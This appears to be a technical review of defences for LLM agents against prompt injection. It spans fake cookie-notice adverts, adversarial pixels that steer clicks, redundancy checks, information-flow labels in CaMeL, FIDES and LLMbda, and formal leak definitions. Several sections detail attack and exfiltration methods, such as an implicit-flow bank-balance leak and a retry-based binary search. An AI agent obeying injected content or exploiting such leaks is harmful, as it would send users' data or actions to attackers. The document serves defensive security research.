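Cookie notices are so common on websites that the plans check for one whatever the user's task. In the first attack, the attacker buys advertising space and makes the advertisement look like a cookie notice. The quarantined model reports a notice, the program takes the branch for dismissing it, and `find` returns a position inside the advertisement. The click then opens the attacker's site. With no extra checks, the attack worked every time the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the one the attacker expected. It failed against some plans that searched only for buttons, because a simple image advertisement can't contain a real button.

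Advertising networks often check where an advertisement leads. An attacker can get around this by making the first fake notice lead to a harmless site with laxer rules, where a second fake notice leads to the attacker's site. The plan allows for a cookie notice on each new page, and the search runs on whatever the screen shows then. The planner gets no information about which page the agent has reached, so it can't tie the search to a particular page.

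The second attack alters the pixels of a banner on a medicines website. The user wants the site's natural products database. The altered banner, which looks like random noise, makes the quarantined model return the position of a link to a particular drug and explain that the drug is a natural product. The agent then clicks a genuine link, with a plausible explanation for doing so. A drug company could use this to draw traffic to its product.

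Foerster and colleagues count both attacks as branch steering, although the second mainly corrupts the position of a click. This second attack also needs more preparation. They computed the pixels for one page over 2,000 rounds, with full access to the quarantined model (UI-TARS). Their example shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

### Two redundancy checks

Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such attacks by checking the quarantined model's answers against other evidence. If a check finds a likely attack, the run stops.

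The first check, DOM Consistency, has another model compare the proposed click with the browser's internal outline of the page. An ordinary image advertisement appears in that outline inside a frame marked "Advertisement". But some advertisements contain their own web code, and an attacker who writes that code can make the outline show a cookie notice instead. The second check, Multi-Modal Consensus, adds a model from another company, which looks at the screenshot, the instruction and the quarantined model's answer.

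| Check | Fake notices detected | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DOM Consistency | 6 of 10, with image advertisements | 4 of 17 |
| Multi-Modal Consensus | 5 of 10, with advertisements containing code | 3 of 17 |

The two checks were tested on only a few cases, and against different versions of the attack. Even so, either check would let a fake notice through about half the time, and an advertisement can reach thousands of agents. Each check also stopped three of the eight Chrome tasks, typically because it misclassified a real cookie notice as fake.

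The checkers that produced these results were told to look for this specific kind of attack. A broader description would catch other attacks but stop more legitimate work. The altered banner passed both checks even when Foerster and colleagues accepted many false alarms for security. The full set of checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

### How far the plan confines a click

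Foerster and colleagues reply that the split still confines the attacker to actions already in the plan, and that attacks get harder as they depend on more specific plans. They set out what each of the attacker's goals would require:

| Attacker's goal | What he needs |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to his own site | One false answer to a routine search |
| Make the user's task fail | One false answer |
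| Get a click on an element he chooses | Altered pixels, if he can't disguise the element convincingly |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already includes this step, at least two consistent false answers, and a user who is logged in |
| Steal data | A plan that reads data and then sends it, with false answers at both steps |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible by design |

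The last row has some experimental support. Zingrillo and colleagues tested the original system on 51 injection attacks from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents, and it blocked all of them. The split also makes long attacks difficult because each additional step needs another suitable action in the plan and another false answer.

But far fewer actions count as "an action that isn't in the plan" when the plan consists of clicks, because a click can do anything the current screen offers. *Secure-CUA* reports that the forum attack that turned an upvote into a downvote worked in four of five runs. The program took its usual branch, so protecting the conditions that choose between branches would not have helped. *Secure-CUA* compares this to a classic software attack that overwrites the stored address of a function, so that an unchanged call runs different code. The attacker corrupts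 only an argument, but the user still gets an action that nobody requested.

The ranking therefore understates the risk of harm that takes a single click. A bank transfer may well need several coordinated false answers, but clicking a button that approves a request or deletes a project needs only one, if the button is on a page where the plan clicks something else. When Zingrillo and colleagues restricted COBRA to approved websites but not to particular operations on them, all 14 attacks that aimed at a different operation on the same site succeeded. In one, the user wanted to comment on an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and the attacker wanted to add an access key to a project.

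Redirecting the agent to the attacker's site is the easiest goal in the table, and Foerster and colleagues consider it the most harmful outcome of the cookie attack. Once the agent is there, the attacker controls everything the quarantined model sees, including the evidence for the plan's later checks. For example, if the next step is to type the user's address into a form, the attacker can provide the form.

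Making plans specific also conflicts with making them work. The scheme that raised the score from 11 tasks to 35 gives the planner standard routines for common situations, and the cookie attack exploits one of them. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that longer plans have more places to attack and that detailed planning instructions make plans easier to predict.

### Why policies don't fit clicks and keystrokes

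A policy for `send_email` can require a trusted recipient because the tool has an argument for the recipient, but a click has only a position. That position normally comes from the screen, so a rule against untrusted positions would block nearly every click, while a rule that accepted them would allow the downvote. Keystrokes have a similar problem, because typed text goes into whichever field is active and the Enter key may start a new line or submit an order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch a semantic gap, in which people express a policy at one level and software has to enforce it at another. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested their system without policies.

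One solution is to check the requests that a click makes the browser send to websites, since paying a bill and opening a menu produce different requests. *ceLLMate* (2025) intercepts these requests, and COBRA combines this with a branching plan. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. Suppose a plan buys an item if it costs at most $50, and the quarantined model returns a price of $40 for an item that costs $80. The program takes the branch for buying, but COBRA blocks the purchase request if it contains the real price.

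Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark called STEER-Bench to test this. Attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier split system, barely better than the 94.4% for an ordinary agent. None succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97% of the earlier system's performance on harmless tasks. Both comparison agents used a small model to read the screen, and a stronger one might resist more attacks. The benchmark's definition of "branch steering" is also broad, so the 89.5% includes attacks that change a value without changing the branch.

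COBRA's zero attack success rate counts only attacks whose harmful action breaks the limits on the current branch. If a false "yes" about the delivery led to a payment to the right supplier, the plan would allow it. COBRA would probably make that payment, since the user named the delivery note as the evidence. COBRA also can't check a price if the purchase request contains only item numbers. To tell operations on the same site apart, it needs an approved list of that site's operations, which few websites publish.

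Another approach is to hide untrusted parts of the page from the model that chooses where to click. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled placeholders. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can't mislead the agent, because the agent sees only the placeholder. The agent can still send restricted questions about the hidden content to a quarantined model. *Secure-CUA* uses similar masks and completed 53.6% of its tasks, close to the 55.1% completed without the defence.

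Masking works only if the software finds all the untrusted regions. A language model that saw only the page's structure missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, but 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Answers about the hidden content can still be false. Nikolić and colleagues note that one wrong answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" would usually just spoil the task. A wrong answer becomes dangerous when the agent is choosing which of several items to act on, because the attacker can get their own item chosen. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering, which helps when only one item should match.

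Developers can also replace clicks with named operations. Jiang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing*, propose functions with documented behaviour and tags that policies can use. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that writes its program with such functions. It completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent, and no attack in their security test succeeded. However, they had to build the functions for each website by hand. They also exclude attacks that select among existing branches, so a dishonest seller might still get Baya to buy a counterfeit.

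With named operations, ordinary code can often evaluate the conditions too. Piet and colleagues examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that 81% need no language model while the program runs, if each site offers a complete set of functions. For instance, a program can find the highest-rated headphones under $200 by comparing prices and ratings as numbers, so an instruction hidden in a review has no effect. A seller can still post fake ratings, but Piet and colleagues exclude this from their threat model because it would also mislead a human shopper.

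## Labels and policies on values that cross the boundary

Software can't verify that an address in the meeting notes is Bob's, but it can record that the address came from the notes and that outsiders can edit them. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, keeps such records systematically. Every value carries a label, and the software derives each new value's label from the labels of the values that went into it. It checks the labels before the data reaches a tool that could do harm.

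### How labels combine

In their simplest form, as in FIDES, labels mark each value as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret. A message that quotes both a stranger's email and the user's bank balance is therefore untrusted and secret.

Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written to a value and everyone who may read it. When a program combines two values, the list of possible writers grows and the list of permitted readers shrinks. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

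Nobody can say for certain which parts of a prompt shaped a language model's answer, so Costa and colleagues label the answer as if it depended on everything the model had read. This makes labels nearly useless for an ordinary agent. Once it has read untrusted notes, every action it proposes is untrusted, even an email to someone the user named. Garby and colleagues found that an ordinary email agent could never satisfy a policy that required trusted text. Keeping untrusted content away from the planner solves the problem, because the planner's decisions and the text it writes stay trusted.

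### The check before a tool call

A policy is a rule about the labels that a tool call may carry. Costa and colleagues give two examples:

- an agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all the arguments are trusted;
- a tool may send information only to people who are permitted to read it.

In Bob's case, suppose that the user, Bob and the attacker can all read the notes, since all three attended the meeting. The user, Bob and one other colleague can read the document. The values in the program would then have these labels:

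| Value | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | No, because the attacker can edit them | User, Bob, attacker |
| `address` | No, because it comes from the notes | User, Bob, attacker |
| `title` | No, because it comes from the notes | User, Bob, attacker |
| `document` | No, because an untrusted title selected it | User, Bob |

In FIDES, a tool's result takes on the labels of the tool's arguments as well as those of the data it reads. So the document counts as untrusted even if nobody outside the company has ever touched it. This is sensible here, since the attacker may have chosen which document the agent fetched. The colleague is removed from the list of readers because she can't read the notes.

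The rule about trust blocks the email. It would also block an email to Bob's real address, because that address would come from the notes too. Willison explains that CaMeL can send the email without the user's approval if the user's policies already list the address as trusted. Otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the email.

The rule about readers would, on its own, allow the email to Bob, who may read the document, and block the email to the attacker, who may not. But if nobody has shared the document with Bob yet, which may be why he asked for it, the rule blocks the email to him too. It also doesn't stop the attacker from having the wrong document sent to Bob, as long as Bob is allowed to read it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about readers only limits where information can go and doesn't prevent prompt injection.

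One policy can use both kinds of label. In Garby and colleagues' banking agent, a payment's recipient must be trusted and must also be permitted to read the payment's amount, date and subject line. The second condition prevents an injection from hiding a secret in the subject line of an otherwise acceptable payment.

### CaMeL's tags and FIDES's labels

CaMeL attaches two tags to each value in its program, one for the value's sources and one for its permitted readers. The right tags can depend on the data. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a calendar event, whose permitted readers depend on who is invited and whose description may be trusted if the user wrote it but not if somebody else did. CaMeL's policies are short Python functions. Each function receives a tool call, its arguments and their tags from the interpreter, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.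 One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

FIDES labels values too, but it also labels the messages in the planner's conversation and the planner's decisions. CaMeL needs labels only on values because its planner normally finishes before any data arrives. The FIDES planner keeps making decisions as results come in, and it may have used `inspect` to read some of them. Each call therefore has one label for the decision and another for each argument. For example, the decision to email Bob can be trusted even if the address, which the controller takes from a variable, is untrusted. If the planner has inspected the notes, the decision is untrusted as well.

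With the same policy, the two systems would make the same decision about the email to Bob. They differ more in how they handle conditions.

### Normal and strict mode

A program can leak a secret without copying it, through its choice of branch. This is called an implicit flow. In one plan in Dongol's formal model, the quarantined model answers a question about private notes, and the program sends an outsider 1 or 0 depending on the answer. The planner wrote both numbers into the program, so they are public, and a policy that checks only arguments allows either message. But an injection can make the quarantined model answer a different question, such as whether the notes mention a takeover, and the outsider then learns that answer instead.

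CaMeL's normal mode doesn't catch this, because its tags follow values only as the program copies and combines them. Its strict mode also tags values with the conditions that control them. Both the 1 and the 0 would then be tagged as secret, like the notes, so a policy could block either message.

Strict mode also affects branch steering. In normal mode, the payment that depends on the delivery note passes a policy that requires trusted arguments. In strict mode, the payment counts as untrusted because the note is untrusted, so the same policy would block it. This prevents a false "yes" from triggering the payment, but it also prevents the agent from paying when the goods have arrived.

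Costa and colleagues chose not to track secrets this way in FIDES because they argue it would forbid nearly all publicly visible actions after the agent has read something secret. They accept that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may learn a limited amount from the agent's decisions. Web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones, make the same compromise. This compromise is reasonable for a general office assistant, which reads private data in almost every task. An agent that handles a few very sensitive records might be better off with strict mode, despite the extra interruptions.

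### A leak through a branch that doesn't run

Tracking conditions turns out to be harder than it looks. Garby and colleagues studied an attempt to find out whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. The obvious program sends the attacker an email if it is. CaMeL blocks that email because it depends on a secret condition. A slightly longer program gets the same information out:

```
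1  tmp = True
2  rich = True
3  if account.balance > threshold:
4      tmp = False
5  if tmp:
6      rich = False
7  if rich:
8      send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

The table follows the program through both possible runs:

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance not above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public | `tmp` and `rich` are True and public |
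| 3 | The secret condition is true | The secret condition is false |
| 4 | `tmp` becomes False and secret | Skipped, so `tmp` stays True and public |
| 5 | The condition is false | The condition is true, and public |
| 6 | Skipped, so `rich` stays True and public | `rich` becomes False and stays public |
| 7 | The condition is true, and public | The condition is false |
| 8 | The email goes out | No email |

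When the balance is high, the secret value in `tmp` only causes line 6 to be skipped, and CaMeL doesn't change labels on a branch it skips. When the balance is low, line 4 doesn't run, so neither variable becomes secret. Either way, `rich` ends up public and equal to the secret fact, and the attacker learns that fact from whether the email arrives. An interpreter that tracks only the lines it runs can't catch this, because the leak depends on a line it didn't run. Garby and colleagues trace the example to work by Fenton in 1974.

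An attacker who can't influence the plan can't get the planner to write this program. The leak therefore matters mainly when another defence has already failed, such as when a supplier's tool description has misled the planner and only the policies remain. A planner might also write something similar by accident, since programs often set a flag under one condition and test it under another. Because of the same gap, a value can depend on an untrusted condition and still count as trusted.

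The leak does not appear in benchmark results. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every banking run that Garby and colleagues completed. But AgentDojo's attacks were designed to take over an agent, not to exploit faults in label tracking.

### Retries and strings

CaMeL's policy check can itself reveal a secret if the agent is allowed to try again. Whether the check blocks a program may depend on secret data, and the loop that asks the planner for a new program runs outside the interpreter, where nothing has a label. Suppose a bank balance is a whole number of dollars from 0 to 65,535. The leak could work like this:

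1. A program tries to send a forbidden email if the balance is above 32,767. Otherwise it makes a harmless mistake. Both outcomes end in an error and a retry.
2. The planner finds out which kind of error occurred, and so which half of the range contains the balance.
3. The next program tests the middle of that half. The interpreter starts it with a clean record, although the new threshold depends on the secret.
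4. After 16 attempts, only one value is left. The planner can write it into the next program as an ordinary public number and send it anywhere.

Garby and colleagues point out that leaking a single bit would be unremarkable, because most systems of this kind reveal at least whether a run finished. The harm comes from repeating the leak without limit. CaMeL censors error messages, but this helps only if the planner can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. As with the bank balance program, the attack would work only if someone first got the planner to cooperate.

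CaMeL's fault with strings needs no such cooperation. Its interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program has inserted it into a longer string. For Bob, the planner might quite naturally put his name in front of the address:

```
recipient = f"Bob <{address}>"
send_email(to=recipient, attachment=document)
```

The planner wrote the text around the address, so that text is labeled trusted. The interpreter should combine this label with the one on `address` and mark `recipient` as untrusted. If it marks the whole string as trusted, the policy allows the email, and the system sends the document to the attacker without asking the user.

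Garby and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it may be their most serious finding for ordinary users. An uncompromised planner could trigger it with a common line of Python, and the attacker only needs to change the address in the notes.

### Putting the whole agent inside the tracker

The string fault is an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix. The other two leaks are harder to repair because they come from lines that don't run and from the loop around the program, neither of which the interpreter tracks.

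Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which the entire agent runs under label tracking. Variables in LLMbda can't change once defined, so a program would have to define `tmp` as the result of a conditional expression, and that result takes the condition's label whichever branch runs. A string takes the labels of everything inserted into it.

A program can change its conversation with the model, so the conversation has a label too. If a secret condition determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run, though stopping can still reveal one bit. Model-written code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it, so a retry based on secret data is also secret.

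The interpreter also calls the model. The team's computer-checked proofs are about the interpreter and don't cover mislabeled incoming data or missing checks in the tools, so the developer still has to label the data correctly and put the right checks in the tools.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had also recommended replacing Python with a language designed for security, with limits on loops and simple, explicit conditions. Python programs are hard to analyse in advance because an error can change which code runs next, a variable's type can change and code can inspect itself. But models have not been trained on a new language, and Garby and colleagues partly blame this for some of their agent's failures.

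### Rehearsing on artificial data

If the system tracks the retry loop and the first program fails after reading an untrusted file, everything the planner writes afterwards is untrusted, and the policies will block its payments. The Randori agent does its retries on artificial data to avoid this.

During the rehearsal for a banking task, reading any file returns the same placeholder text, and tools that would send money or change a password do nothing. Once the program works or the planner runs out of attempts, the planner writes a final version for the real account. The planner's instructions say that text copied from the rehearsal, such as transaction subjects, will almost certainly not match the real data, and tell it to have the quarantined model find the right transaction from a description.

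The planner has still read only the user's request, trusted instructions and artificial data, so the final program is trusted and public. A policy can still stop the program, and an observer may learn one bit from that, but the program runs only once, so the test is not repeated.

The rehearsal doesn't check labels, so a program that uses an untrusted recipient can pass every practice run and then fail on the real account, when it is too late to rewrite the program. Garby and colleagues suggest simulating the label checks in the practice runs.

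### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, catches some of these problems earlier. In one example, which closely resembles the request about Bob, a program reads messages from a chat channel, gets Bob's address from the quarantined model and sends a message to that address. CaMeLoT represents the program as five states: a start, one for each of the three steps, and an end. It marks the quarantined model's answer as untrusted and carries that mark over to the message's recipient. nuXmv, a standard verification tool, then searches for a path through the states that breaks a rule. It returns the steps that lead to the untrusted recipient so that the planner can repair the program.

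The check can use only what is visible in the program. CaMeLoT reproduces 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo and leaves the other six, along with most questions about who may read a value, to CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, nobody can know who has access to a shared file until the program finds the file. In a test on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, the planner's program failed to do what the user wanted under both systems in 22 cases. The two systems' results differed on 16 of the other 75, mostly because CaMeL blocked programs based on information available only while they ran.

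CaMeLoT should catch the untrusted address inside a longer string, because its own analysis traces which values went into each argument. It probably doesn't prevent the bank-balance leak, even though it analyzes both branches of every condition. Its published rules pass the untrusted mark from one value to the next, but not from a condition to the values set under it, and it relies on CaMeL for secrecy.

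CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the whole plan, which CaMeL's policies can't easily express because they look at one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven such rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can do, so the result shows a difference in which rules the two systems can enforce but gives little evidence of how often such plans occur. A rule of this sort would help with the delivery note, because a developer could require every plan to check the warehouse's own records before making a payment.

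### The response from multi-CaMeL's developers

Multi-CaMeL, the version for teams of agents, extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it could inherit all three faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to two of them. They accept that their interpreter can miss the influence of a condition. They say this affects the current program but not the argument for the design, which assumes the interpreter enforces the separation between instructions and data. The retry leak doesn't apply because multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed runs. They add that the classical approach of listing hidden channels and narrowing them may not be enough as agents become more strategic.

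The first concession matters less than it might seem to. If the orchestrator's program uses an untrusted answer to pick one of two instructions for another agent, and the interpreter misses the dependence, the attacker can choose between two texts that the planner wrote. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee already permits that kind of choice. The attacker could get their own words through only if the program rebuilt the text piece by piece using conditions.

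The fault with strings is more dangerous for them because it could let an attacker put a whole sentence into an instruction that the next agent's planner reads. They don't discuss it in their response.

### Endorsement

With perfect tracking, a policy that requires a trusted recipient will never let the agent send anything to an address from the notes. Many useful requests have this form. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. Three of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which is impossible if the action requires trusted data and the file is untrusted. The agent needs some way to declare that it will trust a particular value. In LLMbda the planner can write this into the program, which for Bob would look roughly like this:

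```
send_email(to=endorse(address), attachment=document)
```

The interpreter marks the address as trusted, and the policy lets the email through. The same would happen with the attacker's address, because marking an address as trusted doesn't verify that it is correct. A policy that checks only trust therefore leaves the agent as exposed to the altered notes as it was in the dual-model pattern. The payment file that fooled Randori got through in the same way.

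Garby and colleagues argue that endorsement is justified in that case because the user told the agent to act on the file. But a user who says that Bob's address is in the notes has delegated the choice of address in the same sense, and probably did not intend to trust everyone who can edit the notes.

Endorsement is less risky if it changes only the trust half of a label, as in LLMbda. An endorsed password is still secret, and a document keeps its list of permitted readers. If the email tool also checks that list, the agent can endorse the address from the notes and still refuse to send the document to the attacker, because he isn't on the list. Checking readers doesn't prevent a payment to the wrong account, though, because the payment causes harm without revealing anything.

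LLMbda also disables endorsement in code that runs only because of an untrusted condition or that a model wrote after reading untrusted text. An attacker therefore can't endorse his own data just by injecting a line of code.

An attacker might get around this if an earlier step has already endorsed the text the model reads. The code the model writes would then count as trusted, and so would any endorsements that code makes. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that permanently marks every endorsed value and anything derived from it, and refuses to endorse marked values. None of the plans in their banking tests endorsed a value twice, so the stricter version would not have blocked any of them.

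These limits don't stop an honest planner from endorsing too much. It decides what to endorse before it has seen the data, and the basic language lets it endorse every value that a policy might reject. A short fixed list of acceptable values would prevent this but would also rule out payments to new payees. Each endorsement is at least an explicit line in the program, which a person or a static check can find. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES, where a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no because of its type. Someone reviewing a run afterwards can't easily tell whether accepting that value was a harmless exception or a leak.

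The planner can sometimes avoid endorsement by taking Bob's address from the user's contacts. If he isn't there, the user can endorse the address by approving it, instead of leaving that to a program. People make mistakes too. Willison cites the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while jet-lagged. A bare "Send this email?" is easy to approve without thinking. With the labels, the controller can show the user the full address and explain that it came from notes that someone outside the company can edit.

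## What has been proved about these designs

Tests can show that known attacks fail, but covering untried attacks requires a proof. A proof about leaks needs an exact definition of a leak, which is hard to give because a useful assistant shares private information on purpose.

Dongol illustrates the problem with an assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who emails to ask for a meeting. Suppose an attacker instead emails the instruction "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. Alice didn't authorise that, but the attacker has learned nothing he couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting. If the assistant can also read a password-reset code, and the attacker's email gets it to include the code in its reply, he learns something that no honest request would have revealed.

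### Three definitions of a leak

Write s for the user's secrets, a for everything the attacker sends, and O(s, a) for everything he then sees. Noninterference requires that what he sees doesn't depend on the secrets at all:

```
O(s, a) = O(s′, a)    for all secrets s and s′ and every input a
```

The calendar assistant fails this test even without an injection, because a different calendar produces a different reply. *GIF* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much information flows through a language model, adds that any token in a model's input may weakly affect any later one. A system that allows no flow therefore either blocks far too much or needs an impractical amount of computation.

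A developer can relax noninterference with a release policy, which lists what a task may disclose. The calendar assistant then meets the relaxed requirement if its policy covers the calendar. Dongol objects that somebody has to write such a policy for every task.

FIDES aims for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues take the steps an agent followed in one run and apply them to different secrets. The agent passes if nothing an attacker can observe changes. The calendar assistant fails this test too, because one of its steps copies the calendar into an email. But an agent can pass while leaking private notes through an implicit flow. If it sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the notes' contents, it passes because each sequence of steps sends a fixed number. The definition also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which isn't true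 of models in ordinary use.

Relative security compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same checks but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. If R(s, a) is what the attacker sees from the reference agent, the requirement is:

```
if   O(s, a) ≠ O(s′, a)      for some input a,
then R(s, a′) ≠ R(s′, a′)    for some input a′
```

If an injection lets the attacker tell two secrets apart, some input a′ must also let him do so against the reference agent, whose model never obeys injections. The calendar assistant passes because the attacker could have sent a genuine meeting request as a′. The version that sends the reset code fails because no email gets the reference agent to reveal the code.

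| Property | Sends the calendar | Also sends the reset code | Sends 1 or 0 depending on private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Release policy for the task | Passes if the policy covers the calendar | Fails | Fails |
| Explicit secrecy | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Relative security | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Relative security classifies these three cases most sensibly, but Dongol points out a weakness. Suppose an assistant is meant to read a guess at a reset code and reply only whether it is right, but an injection makes it send the whole code. For any two codes, guessing the first would also have told them apart, so the agent counts as relatively secure even though it revealed the whole code at once. A stricter version, uniform relative security, requires a′ to depend only on a and not on the secrets. The reset-code assistant fails this version, but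 the calendar assistant still passes.

Relative security also limits only what an injection adds, so an agent can satisfy it even if the plan itself discloses too much. To address this, Dongol proves that any limit on what the reference agent discloses also holds for a relatively secure agent. A developer can therefore check the plan alone against that limit, without considering injections.

### Noninterference for every LLMbda program

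Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for LLMbda, the language in which they built Randori. Roughly, this means that inputs an observer isn't allowed to see can't affect the results the observer is allowed to see. The theorem covers every program in the language, including agents that run code they get from a model. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

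The exact theorem is weaker than this. It compares probabilities instead of single results, because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and it allows a secret to affect whether a program finishes.

For example, a program might ask a model for "heads" or "tails", and the model gives each answer half the time. If the answer is heads and a certain secret is true, the program runs forever. Otherwise it prints the answer.

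| | Heads | Tails | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is false | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Secret is true | 0% | 50% | 50% |

In their definition, Garby and colleagues check whether the two rows could become equal if some of the unfinished runs finished. Here they could, because the unfinished runs in the second row could all have printed heads. Garby and colleagues also tried and rejected a simpler definition, which ignores unfinished runs and compares the rest. Under that definition, the program would seem to leak through its output, because tails would appear in half the finished runs in the first row and all of them in the second.

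The theorem also limits how different the two rows can be. Their distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the printed results, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In this example, the distance and the average probability are both 25%. If a program always finishes, the two rows must be identical.

The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label rises above what the observer may see. This interpreter gives the same results for any two secrets that look alike to the observer, and it finishes at least as often as the real one. Its results therefore provide the common distribution that both rows could reach if probability were added to them.

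Whether a run finishes can still reveal something, though LLMbda's labels also cover the kind of retry loop that makes this dangerous in CaMeL.

Lean can only check what people have stated in it. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to prove theorems about agents' long-term memory, warns that this check doesn't establish that the formal model matches the deployed software. The gap between the two is smaller in LLMbda, because the interpreter in the proofs is also the program that calls the language model. But the proof doesn't cover the network call, and the theorem treats every data source as part of the program, whereas real tools are separate systems.

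Garby and colleagues prove that secrets stay protected whatever an attacker puts in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. Endorsement does weaken the guarantee for trust, which is why the forged payment request got past Randori.

None of this lets the calendar assistant send Alice's calendar to a stranger if the calendar is labeled off-limits to strangers. To allow this, the developer would have to label the calendar as readable by anyone who asks for a meeting, which amounts to writing a release policy.

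### An attacker who decides when the model obeys

Dongol's proofs, from November 2026, assume almost nothing about how well the model resists injections. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool call each one specifies, and a schedule of the steps at which the model obeys. The call's arguments can include anything in the agent's memory, including secrets.

His simplest example is an assistant that looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The attacker's email tells it to fetch a web address that contains the account number. The two agents run like this:

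1. Both read the account number.
2. Both read the email.
3. The real agent fetches the attacker's address, while the reference agent writes the summary.
4. The real agent writes the summary.

The attacker's server receives the account number from the real agent and nothing from the reference agent, so relative security fails.

The verdict on a defence can depend on what the attacker is able to observe. Dongol distinguishes three levels:

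- at the event level, the attacker sees the contents and order of the messages and requests that reach him;
- at the step level, he also sees when they happen;
- an attacker with views can also see refused requests, or which of his own pages the agent reads.

Two ways of asking for the user's approval show the difference. In both, Alice approves a reply before the assistant sends it. In the first, which leaks at every level, her approval allows the next email, whatever it contains. An injected email carrying private data can use up the approval, and the assistant then can't send the reply she wanted.

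In the second, Alice approves the exact email, so an injection can only send that text. This is secure at the event level, as long as the model eventually stops obeying the injection. At the step level there is a small leak. If the private data happens to match Alice's reply, the injected email is allowed and goes out one step early, so the attacker learns that the two are identical. For most users this leak matters much less than the difference between approving a tool and approving a particular email.

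The event level compares only runs in which the attacker receives the same number of messages between the agent's reads of untrusted content. An event-level verdict may therefore miss a leak in which a secret determines whether the attacker receives one message or two, even though he can count them.

### Why tools must go before the first untrusted read

The account-number leak has a simple remedy. A monitor, the part of the controller that allows or refuses each request, can take away the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence, and proves that it works under the following conditions:

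- each injection makes the agent attempt a single tool call;
- the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call at the first untrusted read, and never gives any of them back;
- the model obeys on a schedule that the attacker fixed in advance;
- the attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of the agent's steps.

For runs that end, the agent is then relatively secure at the event level for every plan, every set of injected instructions and every schedule. For assistants that run indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model not obey injected instructions forever.

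The agent can make an injected call only after it has read something untrusted, and by then the monitor blocks the call. The attacker can't see any effect of the block, so the reference agent can match that step by waiting. Both agents take every other step identically, so the attacker receives exactly the messages that the reference agent would have sent. The blind spot about counting messages therefore doesn't affect this result.

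The timing of the revocation is crucial. In a variant, the plan itself asks the monitor to lock the email tool, and the result depends on where the request comes:

| Version | Order of steps | What an injected email can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the attacker's email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the attacker's email, lock, read a secret | Anything private already in memory |
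| Early fence | Lock, then read the attacker's email | Nothing |

In the middle version, the agent reads the secret only after the tool is locked, but it can still leak other private data. An agent may start with private data from an earlier session, and the model can send that data after reading the email and before the lock.

Dongol took relative security from research on computer processors, which save time by running instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to steal secrets. In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking instruction can be enough to stop the leak, because that instruction is already in the program. With prompt injection, however, the injected text introduces the leaking call, and the model may make that call at any point after reading the text.

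An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, each day's report restores the email tool while the model's context still holds an attacker's earlier email. The model then obeys that email and sends the attacker the new report. Starting a new session for each email, and restoring the tools only at that point, fixes this because the new session contains no old text for the model to obey.

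The monitor can block useful work when an assistant has to act on what it reads. In the request about Bob, it would remove the email tool when the agent read the meeting notes, so Bob would never get his document. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the document either. Even a monitor that refuses every action satisfies relative security.

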